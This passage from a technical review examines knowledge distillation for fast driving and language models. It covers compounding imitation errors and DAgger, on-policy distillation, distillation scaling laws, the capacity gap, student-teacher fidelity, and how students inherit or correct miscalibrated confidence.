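A diffusion planner refines random numbers into a path for the car, and distillation can teach a student model to do this in fewer steps. Reddy, Barua and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAPiD* that a fast network trained instead to predict the path in one go tends to average the valid paths. If the car could pass an obstacle on the left or the right, the average of those two paths would run into it.

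Their student instead learns to jump. Training takes a recorded path a and adds random noise to it:

aₜ = αₜ a + σₜ ε

Here ε is random noise, t is the noise level, and αₜ and σₜ set how much of the path and how much noise the mixture contains. The teacher then performs a single denoising step, which gives a slightly cleaner version. From the noisier version, the student must predict the same finished path that a slowly updated copy of itself predicts from the cleaner one. At the lowest noise levels, a second term ties the student's prediction to the recorded path. Because each noise level has to agree with the one below it, the correct answer spreads upwards until the student can turn pure noise into a path in one jump. Different starting noise can still lead to different paths, so the student keeps several options open. (*RAPiD* also adds a small reward for paths that a separate network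 rates as safe.)

The student drove better in simulation with two steps than with one, scoring 82.1 out of 100 instead of 78.0. Four or eight steps brought no further gain, which Reddy and colleagues attribute to having trained it for two steps.

### Why errors compound

The simplest way to distill a language model is to have the teacher write answers and train the student on them as if they were correct. This requires only the text, so it works even if the teacher belongs to another company that doesn't reveal the teacher's probabilities. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes two weaknesses. The student can pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. It also trains only on situations the teacher gets into. The lab compares this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose games rarely reach the positions a beginner ends up in.

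In a car or a robot, the second weakness can be serious. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the standard analysis. Suppose a task takes H steps (the horizon) and each step has a cost between 0 and 1, for example 1 for being off the road. Let ε be the probability that the student chooses a different action from the teacher, measured in the situations that occur when the teacher is in control. If J is the expected total cost of a run, then

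J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + εH²

The square comes from multiplying the number of steps where the student can make its first mistake by the number of steps it can then get wrong. The first mistake can happen at any of H steps, with a probability of about ε at each. After that, the student is in a situation its training never covered, and it may get all the remaining steps wrong, up to H of them.

Suppose a car receives 20 commands per second for 10 seconds, so H is 200, and ε is 0.001. If mistakes did not affect later steps, a run would average 0.2 wrong steps. The upper bound is 40. If the first mistake made every later step wrong, the average would be about 19, or about 71 for a run twice as long. A test on the teacher's recorded drives would show 99.9% agreement in all cases.

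### DAgger

Ross and colleagues' remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which trains the student on the situations that it gets itself into:

1. The teacher controls the machine, and the student trains on the recorded situations and actions.
2. The student controls the machine. For each situation it reaches, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken.
3. The student trains again on all the data collected so far.
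4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat many times, and the engineers keep the version that does best in validation.

The error rate ε now refers to situations that the student itself reaches. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. Then

J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uεH

Each mistake now adds at most u to the extra cost, so the bound grows in proportion to the horizon rather than its square. (The guarantee for DAgger itself adds a constant and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH.) With u = 5 and the same H and ε as before, the extra cost is at most 1, down from 40. In practice ε will probably be higher than before, because the student's own actions lead it into some awkward situations. The bound is also this small only if the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes. If one wrong action can send the car over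 a cliff, u may be as large as H, and the bound is no better than the first one.

The researchers tried this in two video games. In a kart race, a simple student that learned only from a human player's laps kept falling off the track. More laps didn't help because they were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the student stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the student that copied its runs never learned what to do right next to one and often got stuck there. The DAgger student also got stuck at first, but the teacher then labeled those situations for it.

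DAgger suits distillation well because a teacher model can label far more situations than a person could, and it can take seconds over each one because the labels aren't needed in real time. But a half-trained student has to control the machine during data collection, which would be reckless on a public road, so this step needs a simulator or a closed track. DAgger also allows the teacher to take some of the actions in the early rounds.

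### How bad is compounding in practice?

The εH² bound describes the worst case, and later work has revised it in both directions. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that plain copying can also achieve error that grows only linearly with task length, if training uses the logarithmic loss (the cross-entropy above) and the teacher always takes the same action in the same situation. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between student and teacher did not widen on longer tasks after scores were adjusted for length. However, the proof assumes that the student can represent the teacher's behavior exactly, which is doubtful in distillation because the student is much smaller.

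For continuous actions, such as steering angles, the worst case is worse than quadratic. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, note that a student can match a chess move exactly but can only approximate an angle. They proved that the error of a smooth, deterministic student can grow exponentially with the horizon, even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. In one simulated system, every student they trained ended up doing worse than a controller that did nothing. They built that system to be difficult, so the result doesn't show how often students fail this badly in practice.

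Diffusion policies did better than simple copying in that system, and students that executed four or eight actions at a time did better still. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies: chunking actions this way and collecting more varied data. But long chunks delay the robot's reactions, as in π0.5's LIBERO setup.

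### On-policy distillation of language models

A language model also works in a closed loop, because each token it writes becomes part of its next input. Agarwal and colleagues therefore adapted the idea behind DAgger to text. The student writes an answer, the teacher computes its own probabilities at every position in that answer, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This method is called on-policy distillation, where a "policy" is a rule for selecting actions. The student must already be able to write passable answers. The teacher had about 3 billion weights, and the students had 77 to 800 million. On-policy training improved the students 2.1 times as much as the usual distillation methods did in summarization, 1.7 times as much in translation and 1.9 times as much in arithmetic.

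In Thinking Machines Lab's example of the signal, the student is asked how many ice cubes are left in a hot frying pan and treats the problem as pure arithmetic. The teacher assigns low probabilities to the words where the student's reasoning goes wrong, so training penalizes those words. It does not assign a low probability to the wrong final answer, because that answer follows naturally from the text before it.

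The lab started with a student that had trained on 400,000 teacher-written answers and scored 60% on a mathematics competition. On-policy distillation raised the score to 70% in about 150 training steps. The lab estimated that reaching 70% with more teacher-written answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation. In driving, Huang and colleagues used the method for the spoken-style commentary of their *RT-VLA* student, whose score rose from 47.0 to 50.9, compared with 51.8 for the teacher.

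The linear bound assumed a teacher that can recover from the student's mistakes, which language models cannot always do. In *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a student that got stuck repeating itself. The teacher gave the repeated tokens a high probability, presumably because another repetition was the most likely continuation, so training did not discourage the loop. They also found that two models may split the same text into different tokens. The teacher then gives a low probability to text it would have written itself, because it would have split that text differently. Ignoring the affected special tokens raised the student's average on five mathematics tests from 36.4 to 40.7. Even a strong teacher may be unsuitable for a given student. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* concludes that the two need compatible ways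 of reasoning, and that the teacher must have abilities the student has not already encountered in training.

The form of on-policy distillation that takes the least compute compares the two models only on the token the student wrote. Fu and colleagues instead compared them on the teacher's top k tokens, after rescaling both sets of probabilities to add up to 1, and the average score rose from 36.4 to 41.7. In *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, Huang and Wei (2026) used the same student and teacher but found that the rescaled version did worse, averaging 33.4 over six tests against 37.2 for the single-token version. After rescaling, the loss no longer depends on how much probability the student gives to tokens outside the top k, and in their runs that share kept growing. Adding one entry for all the other tokens combined stopped the growth and raised the average to 38.7. Fu and colleagues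 had also kept the student from writing very unlikely tokens during training, which may explain part of the disagreement.

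## How much average accuracy is lost, and does the student really copy its teacher?

Developers mostly judge a student by its accuracy, the share of inputs it answers correctly. But distillation trains the student for fidelity, which is how closely its outputs match the teacher's. A student with perfect fidelity would repeat the teacher's mistakes, and a student can be about as accurate as its teacher while making quite different mistakes.

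### What recent students retain

Some students lose almost nothing on the headline measure, as *RT-VLA*'s driving student showed. The results are more mixed in language and code:

| Task | Teacher's size | Student's size | Teacher's accuracy | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics problems | 14 billion weights | 7 billion weights | about 87% | 81.9% |
| Average of 15 language tests | 8 billion weights | 1.7 billion weights | 46.6% | about 41% |
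| Spotting equivalent pieces of code | 476 MB | 3 MB | 96.7% | 95.5% |

The mathematics result comes from Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*. They report each student's best score at any point in training, which makes the results look slightly better. A student with 0.5 billion weights reached only 37.7% with the same teacher.

In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) also trained a student without distillation, which scored 40.1% on the language tests. Distillation therefore closed only about one point of the 6.5-point gap with the teacher. The teacher had also trained on six times as much text, so its size doesn't fully explain the rest of the gap.

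The code models look the most successful. In *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2025), a student less than a hundredth of the teacher's size lost 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. The loss is less trivial when counted in errors, because the student got 4.5% of the cases wrong and the teacher 3.3%, an increase of more than a third.

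### A formula for the student's loss

In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) fitted a formula to 697 distillation runs with language models to test whether developers can predict the result before they train the student. They varied the number of weights in the student (N_S) and in the teacher (N_T), and the number of tokens each trained on (D_S and D_T). The models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. They measured each model's loss, here the average cross-entropy on web text it had not seen.

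Without a teacher, the student's loss follows a standard pattern:

L₀ = E + (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

More weights or more tokens reduce the loss, with diminishing returns, towards a minimum of E that no model can beat. With a teacher whose own loss is L_T, the student's loss becomes

L_S = L_T + L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T / (d₁L₀))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁) × (A′ / N_S^α′ + B′ / D_S^β′)^γ′

The remaining letters are constants that the researchers fitted to the data. Everything after the first L_T is how far the student falls short of its teacher. The part in square brackets compares the teacher's loss with L₀, the loss the student would reach alone. The shortfall is very small if the teacher is only slightly better than that, and large if the teacher is far better. N_T and D_T don't appear because they affected the student only through the teacher's loss.

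With the published constants, the formula gives these losses for a student with 198 million weights:

| Teacher's loss | Student trained on 4 billion tokens | Student trained on 128 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 2.79 | 2.48 |
| 2.4 | 2.64 | 2.48 |
| 2.2 | 2.58 | 2.45 |
| 2.0 | 2.54 | 2.47 |
| 1.9 | 2.53 | 2.48 |

A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a teacher with about 2.4 billion weights trained on 48 billion tokens, and a loss of 2.0 to one with 7.75 billion weights trained on 155 billion tokens. In the right-hand column, the weaker teacher produces the better student. The differences in that column are only slightly larger than the formula's error of up to about 1%, but Busbridge and colleagues also saw weaker teachers produce better students in their experiments.

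### When is a teacher worth its cost?

In the table, every teacher helps a lot when the student trains on 4 billion tokens, but even the best one hardly helps at 128 billion. Busbridge and colleagues found the same pattern throughout. The student's size limits how good it can become, and a teacher gets it closer to that limit with less data. With enough tokens, ordinary training catches up with distillation, and overtakes it unless the teacher is ideal for that student. Larger students need more tokens to reach this point.

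Running the teacher also takes computation. Training a model takes roughly six operations per weight for each token, and running a finished model takes about two. If the student has 1 billion weights and the teacher has 7 billion, each token takes about 6 billion operations for the student and 14 billion for the teacher. With the same total computation, a student without a teacher could train on more than three times as many tokens.

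Distillation therefore saves computation only if the student's training budget is below a certain threshold and the teacher either already exists or has other uses. A developer who needs only one small model and has no teacher should train the small model directly. A company that already has a large driving model has more reason to distill it, particularly if it runs out of labeled driving data before computing power. But the formula describes language models that learn from a fixed collection of web text, and there is no reason to expect its constants to hold for models that steer using camera images.

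### Why a stronger teacher can produce a worse student

Researchers call this reversal the capacity gap. Lu and Liu found it with three teachers, each trained on 300 billion tokens. Their student, with 1.7 billion weights, outperformed an identical model trained without distillation by 4.3% when the teacher was the same size as the student, by 3.5% when the teacher had 3.8 billion weights and by 2.8% when it had 8 billion. These are relative improvements, so 4.3% is less than two points of accuracy. Lu and Liu tried six ways of balancing the teacher's probabilities against the true text and reported the best for each type of test, which may inflate small gains.

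In Bao and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the student with 0.5 billion weights scored 40.8% when its teacher had 3 billion weights, 39.0% when the teacher had 7 billion and 37.7% when it had 14 billion. Each figure comes from a single run. The students with 7 and 14 billion weights instead did best with the largest teacher available.

One explanation is that a better teacher uses part of its ability on things the student cannot learn. Busbridge and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simple mathematical model. Suppose a task has four equally important parts, and a perfect model would give each part a strength of 1. The squares of the teacher's four strengths can add up to at most 1.44, and the student can represent only the first two parts.

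- A teacher that covers only the first two parts can give each a strength of 0.85. The student copies both.
- A better teacher covers all four parts but can give each a strength of only 0.6. The student copies 0.6 for the first two parts and still has nothing for the others.

The second teacher is closer to the perfect model, and its student is further away.

The experiments fit this picture in one respect, since Busbridge and colleagues' students matched their teachers less closely as the teachers improved. *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation* found something similar for image classifiers in 2019. The largest teacher was the hardest to imitate and produced the least accurate student, though stopping the teacher's training early helped.

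But part of the problem may lie in the targets. Li, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch*, found that larger teachers assign more similar probabilities to the wrong answers. If the teacher sees a picture of a lorry and gives "bus" almost the same probability as "bicycle", the student learns less about which things look alike. Exaggerating the differences between these probabilities reduced the capacity gap, which a limit on the student's ability alone would not explain.

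Researchers also disagree about whether the teacher's loss is all that matters. Bao and colleagues found that, of two teachers with the same score, the smaller one produced a better student. Lu and Liu's data may explain the disagreement. Three of their teachers predicted familiar text about equally well. One had 1.7 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, one had 3.8 billion and was trained on 50 billion, and one had 8 billion and was trained on 30 billion. All three improved the student's predictions of familiar text by 3.0 to 3.3%, much as Busbridge and colleagues' formula implies. On unfamiliar kinds of text, such as legal documents and computer code, the improvement ranged from 5.4% with the largest teacher to 7.6% with the smallest. So a teacher's loss on familiar data may be a poor guide to how well its student will handle unfamiliar data.

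### The same score with different mistakes

Suppose a teacher and a student each classify 1,000 camera images as "obstacle" or "clear", and each gets 950 right. Both score 95%. They may still fail on entirely different images:

| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher right | 900 | 50 |
| Teacher wrong | 50 | 0 |

The two models give the same answer on 900 images, so their agreement is 90%. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would reach 100%, and 90% is the lowest agreement possible for two models that are both 95% accurate. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would share two or three of them by chance, and agreement would be about 90.5%.

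If engineers studied the teacher's 50 failures and added a radar check for each kind of image involved, none of those checks would help with the student's failures, which are all on images the teacher got right. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) calls the inference from equal scores to equal abilities the "retention assumption" and argues that it has no logical basis.

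### How faithful are students?

The standard study of fidelity, *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021), distilled an ensemble of five image classifiers into a single network of the same design, using a benchmark of small pictures in 100 classes. Across many ways of varying the training images, the best student agreed with its teacher on 86% of the test images. Students taught by a different ensemble often agreed with the first ensemble nearly as much. Much of the agreement therefore came from both models being right, and rather little from copying.

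Distillation made students more accurate, sometimes because they failed to copy the teacher exactly. When teacher and student were single networks of the same size, the student could be more accurate than its teacher, which a perfect copy could not be. Adding artificial training images made this student match its teacher more closely but lowered its accuracy. When the teacher was an ensemble of three networks, the extra images improved both the match and the student's accuracy, because the ensemble was a better teacher to copy.

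The students disagreed with their teachers mainly because of difficulties with optimization, the search for weights that minimize the loss. In one test, a student agreed with a teacher of the same design on only 79% of the student's own training images after 300 passes through the data, and on 83% after 5,000 passes. Limited capacity was not the main reason, because even students with the same design as their teachers failed to match them. A lack of suitable training images explained only a little of the disagreement.

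The teacher's own weights were a perfect solution, but training from a random start didn't find them. Stanton and colleagues then started the student from a mixture of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the mixture, training still led to a different solution, but at 37.5% the student's agreement with the teacher rose to nearly 100%. A student made by pruning its teacher may therefore be more faithful than one that starts from random weights, although heavy pruning could move it too far from the teacher's weights.

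Later work confirms that fidelity and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Busbridge and colleagues found that a student larger than its teacher can outperform the teacher for a while, but with enough training tokens the student's loss rises until it matches the teacher's. In some of Bao and colleagues' runs, the student's accuracy on new problems fell late in training even as its text kept getting closer to what the teacher would write. The fall was clearest with the smallest teachers. *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification (2026)* offers a theory of how a student can get closer to its teacher without getting better at the task.

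Stanton and colleagues showed that optimization difficulties alone can prevent a student from copying its teacher faithfully, even when the student is large enough to do so. The students in fast systems are usually much smaller than their teachers, so they face limited capacity as well as optimization difficulties. Busbridge and colleagues therefore treat the capacity gap as a gap in learning ability, which includes both what a model can represent and how well training can find it.

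### Testing code models for disagreement

Awal and colleagues built a test called MetaCompress to find differences between teacher and student that accuracy doesn't measure. It gives both models the same inputs and compares their outputs in four ways: whether the answers match, whether the probabilities are similar, whether the student is also confident where the teacher is confident, and whether the two models are about equally accurate at each level of the teacher's confidence. Only the last comparison requires the correct answers.

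The researchers applied it to two teachers, CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, and to students made with three distillation methods. One method, MORPH, from Panichella's *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks*, also trains the student on reworded versions of the code. The two tasks were detecting whether two pieces of code are equivalent and whether a piece of code contains a security vulnerability. Accuracy mostly fell by less than three points, but the students' answers differed from their teachers' on 3 to 7% of inputs in the equivalence task and 29 to 36% in the vulnerability task.

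Both tasks have only two possible answers, so whenever the models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong. That makes it possible to work out roughly how many mistakes they share. For CodeBERT and its 3 MB student, the published accuracies and disagreement rates imply the following numbers per 1,000 inputs:

| Task | Both wrong | Only the teacher wrong | Only the student wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent code | 14 | 19 | 31 |
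| Vulnerabilities | 236 | 148 | 173 |

In the first task, the teacher was right on about two-thirds of the inputs that the student got wrong. In the second, accuracy fell by only 2.5 points, from 61.7% to 59.2%, because the student made 173 new mistakes but corrected 148 of the teacher's. Replacing the teacher with this student would therefore change the verdict on about a third of the code.

Some of these disagreements reflect only small differences in probability. On the vulnerability task, CodeBERT was always less than 80% confident in its answer, so a small change in probability could often flip it. One of its students disagreed with it on 29% of the inputs, although the two models' probabilities were always similar by MetaCompress's standard. To judge how much of this disagreement comes from distillation, we would also need to know how often two copies of CodeBERT disagree when they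 differ only in the random choices made during training. If they disagreed on 25% of the inputs, for example, distillation would explain little of the difference.

The paper's most striking figure, a discrepancy of 62%, comes from one GraphCodeBERT student on the vulnerability task and covers only inputs on which the teacher was at least 90% confident. On 62% of these, the student either gave a different answer or gave the same answer with less than 90% confidence. The second kind doesn't affect accuracy, but it would matter in a system that hands cases to a person whenever confidence drops below 90%.

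## Does the student know when it may be wrong?

A classifier's confidence in an answer is usually the highest probability in its output, so it takes no extra time to compute. Better measures of doubt tend to be slower. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes one for language models, which typically generates about ten answers to the same question and checks whether they agree in meaning. A student that must respond within 50 milliseconds rarely has time for that, so its safety features depend on the ordinary confidence figure and on how well that figure matches the student's accuracy.

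### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of this match is the expected calibration error (ECE). Engineers run the model on N labeled examples and sort its answers by confidence into groups called bins. Then

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, acc(Bₘ) is the share of them that are right, and conf(Bₘ) is their average confidence. Suppose 1,000 answers fall into two bins:

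| Answers | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 70% | 80% | 10 points |
| 800 | 95% | 85% | 10 points |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points. The model is underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the second. These errors partly cancel when averaged, so its average confidence (90%) is only 6 points above its accuracy (84%). The ECE is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy, so we can quickly check published figures against that gap.

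Overconfidence and underconfidence can also cancel within a bin, and rare cases have little effect on the ECE. If a student assigns 90% confidence to all ten overturned lorries in the earlier example but gets only three right, those lorries add at most 0.06 percentage points to the ECE over 10,000 scenes.

### How overconfidence defeats a threshold

Many systems slow down or hand over control when confidence falls below a threshold. Lin and colleagues describe the classic way to choose this threshold, which weighs how bad a mistake is against how bad it is not to act. If slowing down is a tenth as bad as a mistake, a car should carry on only when its answer has at least a 90% chance of being right.

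Suppose two students give identical answers to 10,000 images, so they have the same accuracy, but student B is more confident about the harder ones:

| Images | Share right | Student A's confidence | Student B's confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 1,500 | 85% | 85% | 93% |
| 500 | 60% | 60% | 75% |

With student A, the car slows down for 2,000 images and acts on 80 wrong answers. With student B, it slows down for only 500 and acts on 305, almost four times as many. Student B's ECE is just 2 points, which would look good in most published comparisons, but the car acts on many more wrong answers because student B's confidence errors fall on either side of the threshold.

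### How soft targets affect confidence

Training on ordinary labels tends to make a model overconfident. The cross-entropy loss reaches zero only when the model gives the right answer a probability of 100%, so training keeps raising that probability even on images the student already classifies correctly. The student makes more mistakes on new images than on its training images, but it may be almost as confident. With a soft target, training stops raising the student's probability once it reaches the teacher's.

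How well this works depends on which of the teacher's outputs the student learns from. Busbridge and colleagues measured it in language models, treating each next-token prediction as an answer. Their teachers were well calibrated, with an ECE of 0.4 to 0.6 points. Students with 198 million weights were also well calibrated when they trained on all the teacher's probabilities, and their ECE fell further when the training text grew from about 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. Students that trained only on the teacher's most likely token, as if it were certain to be correct, were overconfident, and more training made this worse.

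This is an extreme version of the distortion that Anshumann and colleagues found with the teacher's top three tokens. If a sentence continues with "left" 60% of the time and "right" 40%, a well-calibrated teacher's most likely token is always "left", and the student learns to be nearly certain of it.

Even such a small student can be well calibrated, though it cannot match its teacher. Suppose it can't distinguish two equally common situations, and the teacher gives an answer a probability of 90% in one and 30% in the other. The student's loss is lowest if it gives the answer 60% in both. If the teacher is well calibrated, the answer is right 60% of the time across the two situations, so the student is less accurate than the teacher without being overconfident.

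This argument depends on the teacher's probabilities being as reliable on the training data as on new data. Busbridge and colleagues trained the teacher and student on different text, and in the shorter runs the 198-million-weight students trained on each passage only once. Studies of image classifiers often train both models on the same small set of pictures, repeated hundreds of times. The teacher has nearly memorized those pictures, so its probabilities for them are too close to 100%. That is probably one reason distilled image classifiers are often overconfident.

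### Inherited overconfidence

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled 17 teachers into two small students on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes. The teachers' calibration error explained 92% and 90% of the variance in the two students' accuracy, while the teachers' own accuracy explained 68% and 56%.

The researchers then softened the teacher's probabilities by dividing its logits by 1.5 before the usual distillation. The table shows the effect on two pairs of models. Overconfidence here is the part of the ECE, in percentage points, that comes from bins where confidence exceeds accuracy.

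| Student | Teacher's overconfidence | Student's overconfidence | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV1 | 9.3 → 1.2 | 16.9 → 8.5 | 72.7% → 73.7% |
| WRN-16-2 | 11.2 → 2.4 | 11.1 → 2.9 | 75.3% → 75.9% |

Kim and colleagues explain the gain in accuracy by treating an overconfident teacher's target as a mixture of a well-calibrated target and the true label. If the true label makes up a share k of that mixture, and the loss already gives true labels a weight of α, their effective weight is α + (1 − α)k. The CIFAR-100 experiments used α = 0.1, so if k were 0.5, the effective weight would be 0.55. More than half of the training signal would then come from the true label, and the student would learn much less about which classes look alike.

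One result weakens the claim that calibration is what matters. For the first pair, softening made the teacher somewhat underconfident, and its calibration error rose on the broader measure used to compare the 17 teachers, which covers the probabilities of all classes. The student still improved, so softer targets may help whether or not they are better calibrated. The study also doesn't report the calibration of an undistilled student, so we can't tell whether distillation made these students more or less overconfident than ordinary training would have.

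Teachers can be far more overconfident than these. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a teacher language model had an average confidence of 74.5% on multiple-choice questions but got only 44.7% of them right. The researchers trained small classifiers, called probes, on the teacher's inner layers and used the probes' predictions as soft targets instead of the teacher's own. The resulting students were better calibrated.

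Students can also pick up overconfidence without training on the teacher's probabilities. *Understanding the Effects of Projectors in Knowledge Distillation* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2023) found that students became overconfident when they directly copied the internal features of an overconfident teacher. Adding a trainable converter between the two models reduced the overconfidence, even when their layers had the same width and didn't need one.

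In on-policy distillation, the teacher may have information that the student won't have in use. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that this training makes language models more accurate but leaves them severely overconfident. For instance, a teacher that can see a worked solution has good reason to be sure of the answer, while a student that must find the solution itself does not. To correct this, the researchers have the student attempt each problem several times and train it to report its success rate as its confidence.

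### Three kinds of teacher

*Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026) compared a well-calibrated teacher, an overconfident one and a weak, underconfident one. The student, a MobileNet with about 2.6 million weights, trained on CIFAR-100 pictures using only the teacher's probabilities. The researchers also tried mixup, which blends two training pictures into one, for example 70% lorry and 30% bus. The teacher supplied the targets for these blends, although it had not trained on such pictures.

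| Teacher | Teacher's accuracy | Teacher's confidence | Student's accuracy | Student's confidence | Student's ECE | Student's ECE with mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 92.2% | 91.9% | 82.8% | 86.4% | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Overconfident | 82.6% | 88.7% | 82.0% | 88.0% | 6.1 | 5.0 |
| Weak | 82.0% | 79.1% | 79.6% | 76.6% | 3.1 | 3.6 |

The second and third teachers were almost equally accurate, but their students differed in confidence by more than 11 points. Each student's confidence was off in the same direction as its teacher's. The well-calibrated teacher's student was overconfident too, because its confidence fell less than its accuracy. A good ECE for the teacher is therefore no substitute for measuring the student's.

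Mixup raised all three students' accuracy by more than it raised their confidence, which reduced the ECE of the two overconfident students but slightly increased that of the underconfident one. Raising the distillation temperature from 2 to 10 while using mixup had a similar effect. ECE fell from 5.0 to 3.7 points for the overconfident teacher's student but rose from 3.6 to 6.7 for the weak teacher's student. Engineers therefore need to know whether a student is overconfident or underconfident before they soften its targets.

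Medina and colleagues also tested an undistilled student, but they report two different ECEs, 14.2 and 4.8 points, for the same accuracy of 81.05%. The lower one cannot be right because it appears next to an average confidence of 91.2%, which implies an ECE of at least 10 points. The undistilled student was therefore much worse calibrated than the distilled ones on either set of figures.

A poor teacher can undo that advantage. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, the weak teacher had an ECE of 15.2 points. Its student was more accurate but had an ECE of 19.4 points. The undistilled student's average confidence was 86.0% and its accuracy was 70.1%, so its ECE was at least 15.9 points. Students of better teachers had ECEs of about 4 points.

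### Temperature scaling after training

Engineers can often correct overconfidence without retraining the student. In temperature scaling, they run the finished student on labeled examples it did not train on and choose the temperature T at which its confidence best matches its accuracy. The system then divides the student's logits by T before turning them into probabilities. This temperature is separate from the distillation temperature, which applies only during training.

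For the lorry picture with logits of 6, 4 and 1, a temperature of 1.5 lowers the confidence from 88% to 77%. The order of the answers stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change, and the extra division takes practically no time. Temperature scaling is therefore an obvious step for any fast student. It might have calibrated Kim and colleagues' students as well as softening the teacher did, but it would not have made them more accurate.

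But T is a single number for all inputs, so it can correct only the average. Suppose a student gives 95% confidence to 1,000 of the labeled images. It gets 92% of the 900 clear-weather images right, but only 60% of the 100 foggy ones. Overall it is right 88.8% of the time, so temperature scaling lowers its confidence to about 89%, and the calibration error for this group almost disappears. When the car drives into fog, the student's confidence is still about 89% even though it is right only 60% of the time, so a system that slows the car when confidence drops below 85% won't slow it.

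A real student would probably be somewhat less confident in fog, but temperature scaling does not ensure that its confidence falls as far as its accuracy. This is the general problem with distribution shift, where the inputs in use differ from those in training. Engineers could choose a new T for fog if they had labeled foggy images and the system could recognize fog, but they cannot do this for conditions that nobody foresaw.

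If there are only two possible answers, temperature scaling can't change which of two images gets the higher confidence, so in a system that compares confidence with a threshold, it has the same effect as moving the threshold. If the student is equally confident about a clear image it gets right and a foggy one it gets wrong, changing the temperature will leave the two confidences equal.

Little direct evidence shows how distillation affects confidence under distribution shift. Medina and colleagues tested their students on foggy, blurred and noisy pictures but reported only accuracy, and Kim and colleagues did not test altered pictures. Huang (2026) notes in *Foundations of Reliable Inference* that better calibration on familiar inputs often makes a model worse at detecting unfamiliar ones. Engineers who choose between students by their ECE on ordinary test data could therefore pick the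 one that is worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Huang's method addresses both problems. It penalizes calibration errors during training, trains the model to give low confidence on unusual images, and adds a separate selector that rejects inputs for which the confidence is likely to be wrong. This gave the best results on familiar and unfamiliar images together, but the system had to reject some inputs. The method also averages the outputs of several versions of the network, which takes time or hardware that a fast system may not have.

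### Agents that act over many steps

A robot carrying out a long task needs to estimate how likely the whole task is to succeed. The simplest method multiplies its confidence in each step, so small errors compound quickly. If a student gives each of 50 steps a 99% chance of success, the product is 61%. If the true chance is 98% per step and the steps are independent, the task succeeds only 36% of the time. In practice, steps tend to succeed or fail together, which has the opposite effect of making the product too low. Lin and colleagues found that overconfidence was the larger effect in short chains of questions, but that the dependence between steps also mattered in simulated household tasks of up to 50 steps.

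A better estimator uses the whole history of the run so far, h, and outputs a probability of success, R(h). Suppose engineers have calibrated such an estimator on the teacher's runs, so that the teacher succeeds 80% of the time when R(h) is 0.8. They then replace the teacher with a student and keep the estimator. Lin and colleagues define the calibration-transfer gap as the largest resulting error:

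Δ = maxᶜ |P(success | R(h) = c) − c|

Here c is any value the estimator can output, and P is the probability of success when the student is in control. If the student succeeds only 55% of the time when R(h) is 0.8, the gap is at least 25 percentage points.

Lin and colleagues give two reasons why the gap may grow. First, the student's small mistakes accumulate and lead to histories that were rare or absent in the teacher's runs, so the estimator has no good basis for judging them. Second, even when the history is familiar, the student may be unable to finish a task the teacher would have finished, which makes the estimate too optimistic. On-policy distillation could reduce the first problem, but it is an open question whether it shrinks the gap.

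This gap is largely untested. Lin and colleagues reviewed 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents, and none measured how well calibrated uncertainty estimates are over complete runs by a distilled student. Developers who replace a teacher with a student therefore have little reason to trust the old estimator until they have checked it on the student's own runs. A single average may not be enough for this check. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, which did not involve distillation, averaging over all steps hid overconfidence that appeared only late in a run.

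## Do rare cases suffer more than the average?

Rare cases often suffer more than the average, but not always. When they do, distillation is only one possible cause, so most of the experiments below compare the distilled student with one trained without distillation.

### Why training gives rare cases so little weight

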